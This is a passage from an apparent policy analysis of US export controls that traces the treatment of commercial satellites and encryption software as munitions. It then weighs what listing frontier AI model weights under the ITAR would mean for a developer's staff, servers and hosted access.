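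Other parts of the scheme were poorly targeted. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), a report to Congress, gives an example involving Russia. The law required security for a table that had held a satellite, even after the satellite had been moved to the rocket, but it did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

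Ordinary sales became harder too. A company needed a technical assistance agreement, approved by State, before it could hold technical discussions with a foreign customer or take part in bidding. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the average wait for an agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. Companies also needed agreements to talk to insurers, and a separate license to tell them what an investigation of a failed launch had concluded. One company complained that a manufacturer had to send the Defense Department the same briefing about a fault ten times, once for each customer.

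Large contracts also had to go to Congress for review. One company said that some foreign customers would not sign a contract until Congress had cleared the sale, but that State could not notify Congress until there was a contract.

The rules on foreign staff had a similar effect. One large company said in the survey, "After several experiences, we do not hire foreign nationals." Another said the steps required for each foreign engineer included getting a license, changing its buildings and computer network, and escorting and monitoring the person at work. It hired foreigners only when it could not find an American with the same specialized skill.

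Universities faced the same rules, and Congress had made no exception for research satellites. A professor could therefore need a license to build a small satellite with foreign graduate students, unless the work qualified as fundamental research or another exemption applied.

These restrictions were different from classification and did not make the industry secret. Companies advertised their satellites, published their accounts and sold to broadcasters around the world, and their engineers did not need security clearances for ordinary commercial work. But the industry did become partly closed to foreigners, and government monitors listened to some of its conversations.

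### How much business did the controls cost?

The 2007 study has the best evidence. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to 274 companies and business units, and 202 replied. The Air Force laboratory combined their answers with industry and launch data, and compared three periods: the years before the transfer, a transition period, and the years after.

| US share of | Before the transfer | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
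| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary satellites only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The industry often quoted the fall in revenue share, but it is measured from an unusually good period for American companies. In the 1990s they built most of the satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, large networks in low orbits that needed dozens of satellites each. The bottom row leaves these out and counts only geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. On that measure, the share fell by 10 percentage points rather than 19.

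Companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR licensing from 2003 to 2006, or about $588 million a year. State denied only about 1% of their applications, and the companies blamed most of the losses on delay. Over roughly the same period, average US satellite manufacturing revenue was $2.4 billion a year lower than before the transfer. If the companies' figures are right, licensing accounts for about a quarter of that drop.

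This comparison is rough. The lost sales include products other than satellites, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to report high losses. But the figure leaves out customers who never asked an American company for a bid.

The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss higher, at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, along with about 9,000 jobs a year, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. Per year, that is over three times the dollar loss that companies reported in the 2007 study. SpaceNews reported that more than 70% of the companies in the association's survey had lost sales because of export controls, though this figure doesn't measure how much they lost.

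The costs fell most heavily on small suppliers. Complying with export controls cost the largest companies about 1% of their foreign sales and the makers of simpler parts and materials nearly 8%. About one company in six had decided not to apply for licenses in the future.

Foreign sales, though, were never more than about a tenth of revenue for the industry as a whole in those years. Total sales grew 44% between 2003 and 2006, helped by government contracts and services such as satellite television, and no company reported laying anyone off because of export controls.

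### Other causes of the decline

The telecommunications slump, the most obvious alternative explanation, would not by itself have reduced the American share, because a slump shrinks the whole market. Commercial launches worldwide did fall from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Boeing complained of overcapacity. But the study's figures imply that world spending on satellites averaged about $10 billion a year both before the transfer and in 2002–2006.

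The timing also supports this. The Satellite Industry Association told members of Congress that the US share of orders for geostationary satellites fell from 76% in 1997 (19 orders) to 45% in 2000 (13 orders). By those figures, total orders rose slightly, from 25 to about 29, so American companies were losing market share before the slump. However, 1997 was their best year, and a few large orders can change the percentages a lot.

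Foreign competition is a better explanation. European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite manufacturers, which introduced three new satellite designs in five years. American manufacturers introduced none after 1999. Many customers also preferred to buy from their own country or region.

American rockets were controlled as munitions both before and after 1999, so the change in the law did not affect their status. Yet their share of the international commercial market fell from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–2006, which the Air Force laboratory attributed mainly to price. Satellite manufacturers, too, might well have lost a good deal of business even if Commerce had kept control of satellites.

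But export controls also helped their foreign competitors. European companies began to advertise satellites and components as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts on the munitions list and so were not subject to State's see-through rule. Over a third of the companies surveyed reported that ITAR-free products had affected them.

Some customers demanded ITAR-free products in their requests for bids. The European Space Agency reportedly spent a year studying the effects of the ITAR, and engineers then redesigned a star tracker, a device that works out which way a satellite is pointing, to use French components instead of American ones. Loosening the rules may not bring a customer back once a European supplier has designed and tested the replacement.

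The benefit to the United States is harder to judge. Chinese rockets made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002. If the munitions listing was meant to keep American satellites and engineers away from Chinese launch sites, it succeeded. In January 2001 the State Department returned without action Loral's application for its next Chinese satellite, Chinasat 8. But the listing was not the only cause, because from September 2001 separate sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan also blocked satellite exports to China.

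### Getting off the list

Members of Congress introduced bills to return satellites to Commerce in 2000 and 2001. One House committee approved the second as an amendment to a larger bill, but the Armed Services Committee removed it. In its defense act for fiscal 2010, Congress asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the munitions list.

In their final report, delivered in 2012, the Departments of Defense and State concluded that most communications satellites and lower-performing imaging satellites were not critical to national security, and that foreign companies sold equivalents. No other major space power treated all commercial satellites as munitions. The departments warned that strict controls could harm security, because countries that stopped buying American parts also stopped revealing to Washington what they were building.

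Their own licensing records supported this. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without extra conditions and another 4% with some. The government refused or returned 0.3%, about six applications, and it returned some only because they lacked information.

The departments found that a country with little experience in space could use commercial satellites and parts to build a basic military communications or surveillance system. But they argued that Commerce could manage this risk with a license requirement for most countries, an exception for the 36 partners and a presumption of denial for countries under US arms embargoes.

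The Space Review reported that some in the industry still doubted that reform would pass in 2012, given past failures. Congress included the reform in the defense act for fiscal 2013, which restored the president's authority over satellites. *Satellite Controls* (Liang, 2012) reported that Congress made an exception for satellites going directly or indirectly to China or North Korea.

State and Commerce then had to write new rules, which they published in May 2014. That November, most commercial satellites moved to a new entry on Commerce's list, ECCN 9A515. Their removal from the munitions list took more than 15 years, compared with less than a year to put them on it.

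The delay arose partly because Congress had listed satellites by statute. If State had listed them by regulation, it could have removed them after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Even then, few officials would have been eager to propose looser controls on space technology soon after the Cox report.

The munitions list still covered military and intelligence satellites, powerful imaging satellites, parts unique to either kind, and communications satellites with classified components. State also kept control of services that help foreigners launch satellites or investigate failed launches, even if Commerce controls the satellite. The reform therefore kept the restriction that Hughes and Loral had violated and removed most of what Congress had added to it.

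Commerce's rules were still strict about China. The usual de minimis allowance for American parts did not apply to satellites going to arms-embargoed countries. In the departments' example, a European satellite with one American connector specially designed for satellites would need a US license to go to China, and the government would presumably refuse it. So a European manufacturer that wanted to use Chinese rockets still had a reason to avoid American parts.

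The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), published shortly before the change, predicted only that the change "may have a positive impact" on competitiveness. BIS had collected surveys from 3,780 organizations, of which 995 had used the export control system for space products between 2009 and 2012. Many respondents did not understand the rules, and moving products between lists does not quickly fix that.

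Market share since 2014 is a poor test of the reform. SpaceX's cheap reusable rockets changed the launch business at about the same time, and the company has since built thousands of satellites for its own Starlink network. Those satellites would have raised American output under either set of rules.

State adjusted the boundary again in 2017, raising the size of telescope that makes an imaging satellite a munition from 35 to 50 centimeters. NASA was then building the James Webb Space Telescope with the European and Canadian space agencies to study distant galaxies. State also removed that telescope from the munitions list, more than two years after most commercial satellites had left it.

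## Cryptography: software controlled as a munition until 1996

Most encryption software came off the munitions list in December 1996, a little over two years before commercial satellites went onto it. Encryption software is a closer precedent for model weights than satellites are, because it is also a file that people can copy and it had a large civilian market by the 1990s.

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, called a key, can read it. Until the 1970s, cryptography belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the government classified the most advanced techniques, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Then banks, software companies and university researchers took it up. The NSA did not want foreign governments to start encrypting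 messages it could already read, and the State Department kept the software on the munitions list.

### Licenses and the 40-bit exception

Category XIII of the list covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The wording applied regardless of who would use the software, so a word processor that could lock a document fell into the same category as a naval cipher machine.

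The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress had requested, describes the licensing. An exporter generally needed State's approval for each particular customer and use, and State had no deadline. As Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, this did not suit the way companies sell software. A program often passes through several resellers, so its maker may not know who the final customer is, and a license could take longer than the customer had allowed for the whole purchase. (Both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and they opposed the controls.)

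The State Department made exceptions. In 1990 it gave up control of products that only checked passwords or detected tampering. Banks could get encryption of any strength for moving money. American companies could usually get licenses for their own foreign offices, but licenses were harder to get for offices owned by a local partner. For example, the rules hampered one multinational's plans to encrypt files at a Chinese-owned support office in China. Intruders broke in and apparently copied its documents and computer files.

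A 1992 deal between government and industry created the most important exception for ordinary software. A mass-market program could move to Commerce's jurisdiction if it used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with a key of no more than 40 bits and users could not alter the encryption. To check this, State sent the company a key and test data, and the company had to return the correctly encrypted result. Companies that wanted to sell abroad without munitions licenses therefore sold 40-bit versions of their products.

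State and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where a user could add it. The regulations did not mention such programs. By the same logic, State could control a model that is harmless as delivered but that a customer could easily fine-tune to do something dangerous.

### How weak a 40-bit key was

A key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values. The simplest way to break the encryption is to try them all, so each extra bit doubles the work.

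In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit RC4 message in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. According to the National Research Council, the machine tested about 830,000 keys per second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
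| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 1.3 × 10^25 years |

An attacker would find the key after trying half of the possible keys on average, and could use more machines. A thousand of these computers could try every 40-bit key in 22 minutes and every 56-bit key in under three years, and a rich government could manage that. But a trillion of them would need about 13 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, nearly a thousand times the age of the universe. Anyone who wanted to read 128-bit messages had to find a flaw in the software or steal the key.

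Before the student, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in the summer of 1995 to break a message protected by the exportable version of Netscape's security system. The message was an order form with a made-up name and address, but a real customer's order could have been broken the same way.

The National Research Council found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise. The limit did not serve the NSA very well either. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few percent of the world's messages had used 40-bit encryption, the NSA could have broken any one of them but would have had trouble knowing which ones were worth breaking.

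### Weaker products, open research

The controls applied only to exports, and Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength at home. But the controls also weakened products sold in the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive, and that version had to work with the export version. Selling both also made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold everyone the weak version or left encryption out.

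The controls even affected products that State had meant to exempt. Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, contained a small amount of code that could also encrypt messages. To avoid trouble, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all of its encryption code, including the part it used to check identities.

The National Research Council was unsure how much stronger civilian products would have been without the controls, because few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal, and many customers did not yet care about security. It still concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide by more than a trivial amount. This was partly deliberate, as the council found that one purpose of the controls was to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed.

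None of this made civilian cryptography a classified field. In the 1970s the government had sought the power to treat cryptographic research as "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone thought of it, as the Department of Energy claimed for nuclear weapons. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers. Academics kept publishing and holding conferences, and bookstores sold detailed manuals.

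But researchers had reason to be careful. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish a new encryption method, it replied that he needed a license even for the academic paper. The department withdrew its claim about the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

### PGP

Philip Zimmermann was a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, and people around the world could download it.

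Federal prosecutors in San Jose began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. Exporting the program without a license was a felony (Weise, *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program*, 1996), and the *Independent*'s Charles Arthur put the maximum sentence at 51 months. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996).

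The prosecutors dropped the case on January 11, 1996, and refused to explain why. Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois (1996), suggested that his client might not have broken the law. He said the government might also have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site is not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Diffie and Landau point out that MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government had not tried to stop it. A jury might have wondered why Zimmermann should go to prison over a program that a foreigner could order from a bookseller and scan.

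These are all guesses. In *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, McCullagh (1996) relayed a warning from the prosecutor, William Keane, not to conclude that the internet was "now free for export". PGP had already spread abroad by then, and a prosecution could not have reversed that.

### Karn's book and disk

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested whether State treated code on paper differently from code on disk. In February 1994 he asked State to rule on *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption algorithms. State answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. State ruled that the disk was a defense article under Category XIII, and rejected his last appeal 15 months after he had first asked.

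Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington, DC, held that section 38(h) of the Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing the designation. Karn had argued that the bar protected only State's decision to put encryption software on the list, not its finding that his own disk fit the description. The judge called this reading "strained and unreasonable" and worried that under it every disappointed exporter would sue.

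The ruling weakens the position of an AI developer disputing whether its model fits an entry on the list, because the developer would be making Karn's argument. But it is a district court decision, so other judges are free to disagree. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after encryption controls had moved to Commerce, without deciding who was right.

Karn's constitutional claims also failed. The judge assumed that the First Amendment protected the source code but found that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. He would not consider whether the control was pointless when the same code was available abroad, because he regarded that as a foreign policy question for the President. He thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book because Karn had conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort, though the extra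 work was only some typing.

State also argued that the public-domain exclusion did not help Karn, because it covered only technical data and the list named encryption software as a separate item. The judge thought this reasonable. If State listed model weights by name, it could try the same argument against a developer that had already published its weights.

### Bernstein, Junger and source code as speech

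Bernstein did better. He wrote his program, Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The State Department controlled encryption software but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output, and Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. Its source code took up fewer than four printed pages.

Bernstein argued that source code is speech, and that the licensing requirement was therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. A federal district judge in California agreed in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December struck down the State Department's licensing of encryption software. Commerce took over the controls that month, so Bernstein challenged its rules too, and won again in 1997.

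The government appealed, and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling 2–1 in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It thought the code kept its protection even though it could run a computer once converted into object code. The majority then found that Commerce's licensing lacked the safeguards a prior restraint needs. Officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, some decisions had no deadline, and applicants could not go to court.

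The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no view on object code. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson compared source code to a tool for building an encryption machine. He wrote that most people who download it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code.

The panel's opinion is not binding precedent, although people often cite it as if it were. On September 30, 1999, a brief order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the appeal. The rehearing never took place. Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case went back to the district court. There the government said it would not enforce several parts of the new rules, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003). The judge then dismissed the case because the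 dispute was no longer live enough to decide, or "ripe" in legal terms.

The surviving appeals ruling is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not rule that Junger could post his programs. It accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, and sent the case back for the district court to consider the relaxed export rules.

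*Junger* binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Most leading American AI companies are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

### The 1996 move to Commerce

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, which transferred nonmilitary encryption products to Commerce. The new rules took effect about six weeks later, on December 30. The move was faster than the one for satellites, which took more than 15 years, because Congress had never put encryption on the munitions list by law.

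The 1996 transfer to Commerce changed less than exporters had hoped. State's licensing staff for encryption moved to Commerce along with the products, and the Justice Department gained a role in reviewing license applications. Commerce's notice in the *Federal Register* (1996) announced new national security and foreign policy controls specific to these items. Exporters still needed a license to send most encryption software to any country except Canada.

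Commerce also withheld several of the usual advantages of being on its list. The exclusion for published software did not apply to encryption in electronic form, and neither did the de minimis rule or the allowance for products already available from foreign suppliers. Posting encryption software online now counted as an export unless the person took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it, which settled, at least on paper, a question the PGP prosecutors had left open.

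By 1996, the law behind Commerce's export controls had lapsed, and Clinton was maintaining them under emergency powers. A memorandum published with *Executive Order 13026* (1996) directed that encryption return to the munitions list, where the law allowed, if Congress passed a new statute that did not let Commerce maintain adequate controls.

In 1993 the administration promoted Clipper, an 80-bit encryption system with a built-in way for the government to read messages, but few people adopted it. The administration later offered companies fairly free export of 56-bit products during 1997 and 1998 in return for a promise to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, and by then customers expected 128 bits.

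### The 2000 relaxation

The main change came on January 14, 2000, when key length largely stopped mattering. A company could export a "retail" product, one it sold widely and did not customize for each user, after a single government review. If it heard nothing within 30 days, it could ship. Anyone could post publicly available source code online if they notified Commerce when they posted it. Commerce kept tighter controls on sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks, where the NSA did much of its listening. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the easing also excluded terrorist countries.

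### Why the government gave way

The plaintiffs' court victories are one explanation, and they fit the treatment of source code well. Commerce freed most of what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish before the Ninth Circuit could rehear Bernstein's case or the Supreme Court could take it up. But the victories don't explain the rest well, because neither man was trying to sell a commercial product in object code, and the government had won against Karn.

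Pressure from industry and Congress explains more. Companies had complained for years, and from 1996 members of Congress introduced bills to loosen the controls. In 1999 one of these bills passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was headed to the floor when Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. The bill's supporters lacked the votes to override a veto, but Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Changing the rules voluntarily also let the administration keep the power to change them back.

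The evidence on foreign availability is mixed. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, which made the controls look futile. But the same year, Commerce and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from a foreign manufacturer. Both findings could be right, since many of the 1,181 were probably specialist products that ordinary offices would not buy. Foreign competition clearly mattered by 2000. In June the European Union announced that it would end its own controls on exports to close partners, and in July the United States dropped its license requirement for the EU and several other countries.

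Diffie and Landau add two causes. Volunteers around the world were writing open-source software, so the government often had no single manufacturer to license. The military also wanted to save money by buying commercial products, but the export rules were keeping strong encryption out of them.

### How model weights differ from source code

The courts that protected source code relied on the fact that people can read it. Weights, which nobody reads, are closer to object code, so a developer arguing that the First Amendment limits controls on its weights would get less help from *Junger* and the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion than it might seem. Exporting weights as a printed book would not work either, because at 5,000 numbers to a page, a model with a trillion parameters would fill 200 million pages.

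Weights also cost far more to create than encryption software. A programmer new to cryptography wrote PGP, and a graduate student wrote Snuffle, so the government could never have kept track of everyone able to produce strong encryption. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, which makes controlling weights more practical, as long as none of those companies publishes a comparable model or operates in a country without the same control.

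Weights are nearly as easy to copy as code. PGP was small enough to pass around on Usenet in 1991. A trillion-parameter model stored as a two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A company has a better chance of noticing a transfer of that size while it is happening, but if the file gets out, the government cannot recall it, just as it could not recall PGP.

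Software companies in the 1990s had to give customers a copy of their encryption programs, because encrypting a message on someone else's computer means trusting them with the message. An AI company can sell the use of a model without handing over the weights. AI companies would therefore lose fewer foreign sales under a munitions listing that covered only the weights than software companies lost under the encryption controls. They could lose more if the listing also covered hosted access.

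Encryption and AI models are both used mostly by civilians, probably by a wider margin for general-purpose models. Encryption that protects a bank transfer protects a military order equally well, so the only way to make it safer to export was to weaken it for every user. An AI developer, however, may be able to remove or block a dangerous ability, such as writing attack code, and leave most of the others intact. The export version of a model might then be more useful to customers than 40-bit encryption was, though anyone who received the weights could try to train the missing ability back in.

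## What munitions status would require of a frontier developer

Suppose the State Department lists the weights of one closed frontier model, and its American developer wants to keep improving the model and selling access around the world. Some investors considered this possibility in April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and Project Glasswing. Park and Shih (2026), in *Mythos, International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Limits of Glasswing*, report that a colleague at their venture capital firm reacted with "This has ITAR written all over it". They thought a listing could limit the model to US persons, complicate hosted access for foreigners and force Anthropic to restrict its foreign employees' access. A listing would almost certainly affect those employees, but its effect on hosted access is much less certain.

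### Registration and compliance staff

The developer would have to register with DDTC even if it never exported anything. Anyone in the United States in the business of manufacturing or exporting defense articles must register, according to *DDTC Publishes New FAQs on Defense Services Performed by U.S. Persons Abroad*, a client note from the law firm Akin Gump. Training a model would presumably count as manufacturing.

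The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) describes the registration process. Registration lasts a year, and the company must ask to renew it 30 to 60 days before it expires. Fees are tiered, and one registration can include subsidiaries. Registration allows the company to apply for permission to export but does not grant that permission.

The company also needs an "empowered official" to sign its applications. Under the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, this must be a US person who is directly employed by the company, has authority over policy or management, and understands the export laws. The official must be free to investigate any proposed export and to refuse to sign without being penalized. At an AI company, this person could delay a foreign data center that the chief executive had already announced.

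The developer must keep complete records for five years after a license expires. Export licenses last up to four years, so it could still be keeping those records nine years after it got the license, when the model would be largely obsolete.

It would also need written rules on which employees may have access to what, usually called a technology control plan. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says that BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in such plans. The article recommends that AI companies also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can generate controlled information that was never stored, and ordinary access logs only record who opened a stored file. It also recommends stricter vetting for people who could do more harm. Most staff would need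 only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists, while the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would need much closer scrutiny.

California law complicates the closer checks on workers. An employer that hires an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on a worker must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the worker request a copy. Still, a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford a compliance department. The restrictions on people and servers would be a greater burden.

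### Are the weights software or technical data?

Many of those restrictions depend on whether the weights count as technical data. State's deemed export rule and its exclusion for encrypted storage both apply to technical data. Software "directly related" to a defense article is technical data. But if State lists the weights by name, they become a defense article in their own right and may not also be technical data.

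The State Department's rules require a company exporting only software to apply under the technical data provisions unless the munitions list specifically names that software. This suggests that named software is not technical data. The department took a similar position against Philip Karn in the 1990s, when it argued that the public-domain exclusion for technical data did not cover his encryption disk.

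If a named entry were read literally, letting an Indian engineer in California copy the weights might not be a deemed export, but sending an encrypted backup to Ireland would be an export. State probably wouldn't accept the first result. DDTC already requires authorization before foreign employees get access to defense articles as well as technical data, and teaching a foreign employee to run the weights would probably be a defense service anyway. Stating in the entry that the weights are technical data would avoid the problem.

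However State classifies the weights, a listing would cover much more than the weights themselves, because technical data includes the information "required" to develop or produce a defense article. For a listed model, this could include the training code, architecture details, training data mixture and logs of failed runs. The ITAR exempt general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, but that description doesn't fit a lab's private findings about training very large models.

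The scope of "required" is unclear. State could argue that a training method is required for a lab's listed model even if the lab also uses it for five unlisted ones. The lab could reply that it is ordinary software engineering. Until State settled the question, a cautious lawyer would probably treat the method as controlled, so foreign engineers who never touched the weights would need licenses too.

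### Foreign employees

DDTC licenses foreign employees one at a time, following the procedure in its *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* (2012). The employer files a DSP-5, the ordinary form for permanent exports, with the employee's passport, work authorization, résumé and job description, and a detailed description of the data. The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement. The license lasts four years or until the employee's authorized stay ends, whichever comes first, but it remains valid if the employee renews the work authorization without a gap.

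The employer must also tell other companies about the employee's status before working with them, so a developer would have to tell a chip supplier before a joint debugging session. If a foreign employee gets access without authorization, the employer has committed a violation and must report it. Friling Law warns that access to a code repository or a system design discussion on Zoom can be enough for a violation.

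AI companies do not publish how many foreign persons they employ. The nearest figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who would need licenses must be lower, because the 70% includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents, and Americans who studied abroad.

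Take an invented lab with 1,000 employees, 400 of whom work on the model itself. If the 70% figure holds for them, 280 are foreign-born or foreign-educated. Suppose that half of the 280 are foreign persons under the ITAR. The lab then needs 140 licenses. (If the share were a quarter, it would need 70, and if it were three-quarters, 210.)

Some of the 140 would not get a license, because the State Department has a policy of denial for Chinese nationals. Just Security cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences did their undergraduate degrees in China. Where people studied is only a rough guide to their citizenship, and one lab's staff may differ from researchers at these conferences. If 38% of the 140 are or once were Chinese citizens, 53 people would have to move to other work or leave.

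The other 87 would have to wait. DDTC took an average of 43 days over a license in the three years to September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). The lab would therefore lose

87 people × 43 days = 3,741 days

or a little over ten person-years of work on the model. The real figure could easily be higher. The average covers every kind of license, and hundreds of applications about an unfamiliar technology might arrive in the same month. DDTC also returns applications that are incomplete, and the company then has to file again.

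The State Department gave companies 240 days' notice before its 2025 revision of the list took effect. With that much notice, the lab could probably get most of its licenses in time. If the listing took effect immediately, all 140 people would lose access on the same day, much as Anthropic's foreign employees did in June 2026.

State's average of 43 days is faster than its reputation suggests, and Commerce may now be slower. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than half of respondents reported average review times at BIS of over 180 days, twice the statutory benchmark. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since State reported its own average and the BIS figure comes from companies with a reason to complain. Satellite companies blamed most of their lost sales on delays at State, but delay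 is no longer an obvious reason for an exporter to prefer Commerce. The stronger reason is that Commerce requires far fewer licenses.

The lab could not solve the problem by advertising for Americans only. One satellite company in the 2007 survey had stopped hiring foreign nationals, but according to Justice Department guidance reported by the law firm Reed Smith (2023), neither the ITAR nor the EAR contains hiring requirements. DDTC warns employers that discrimination based on citizenship status is generally unlawful. To comply with both export controls and anti-discrimination law, a lab would hire the best candidate and then apply for a license.

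Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that talent was "one of our most important advantages" and that changes to immigration policy might make it harder to recruit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). A munitions listing would also make recruiting harder, even if immigration policy stayed the same, and it would do so while the leading labs are hiring more people from abroad. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had 59 certified applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI had 63, up from 20 (Business Today, 2026).

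A foreign company with permission to hold the weights might be able to share them with its foreign employees more easily than the American developer could. Section 126.18 of the ITAR lets such a company share defense articles with employees of other nationalities if the host government has cleared them, or if the company has screened them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. The American developer would need a license for each foreign employee.

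### Servers abroad and the people who run them

Each working copy of the weights in a foreign data center would need State Department authorization, even if the developer owned the data center. A subsidiary organized in Ireland, for example, is a foreign person, so sending it the weights would count as exporting a munition.

State's exclusion for encrypted data could let the developer keep a backup in Ireland, but not run the model there. State created the exclusion in a 2019 Federal Register rule. Under eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the encryption must be at least comparable to AES-128, a common standard with a 128-bit key, and the developer could not use a cloud provider that holds its customers' keys.

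Giving someone access to data only in encrypted form is not an export. An Irish technician could therefore replace a drive holding encrypted weights without a license. Some processors decrypt data only inside a protected part of the chip, where technicians cannot read it, but State's rule against decrypting technical data abroad has no exception for such processors.

If State treated the weights as named software rather than technical data, the developer might lose the exclusion even for its encrypted backup. Commerce's version would still apply, because the Bureau of Industry and Security extends it to both "technology" and "software."

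A developer that kept every server in Virginia would still have to control who could access them. If an administrator in Dublin looked after the servers overnight, the developer would need the State Department's authorization to give her a password that would let her copy the weights, even if she never copied them.

The developer could divide the work so that unlicensed foreign staff maintain the power, cooling and networks, and only US persons or licensed employees hold the keys. Cloud companies already sell separate services to defense contractors on roughly this basis. A popular AI model runs on far more machines than most defense software, though, so the extra staff would cost more, and covering every overnight shift with eligible employees would be harder.

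### Would hosted access be an export?

The State Department does not seem to have said publicly how the ITAR would apply when a customer in Paris uses the model through an app while the weights stay in Virginia. The answer would affect the developer's revenue more than anything else about a listing.

The argument that the developer has exported the weights is weak, because they have not gone anywhere.

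State could argue instead that the developer has released technical data. A model's answer about French wine contains none, though a detailed answer about missile guidance might contain some, whether or not the model itself was on the list. Listing the model would add one new kind of technical data, the information required to operate it. General descriptions and basic marketing are exempt, but a detailed manual for customers who want to modify the model might not be.

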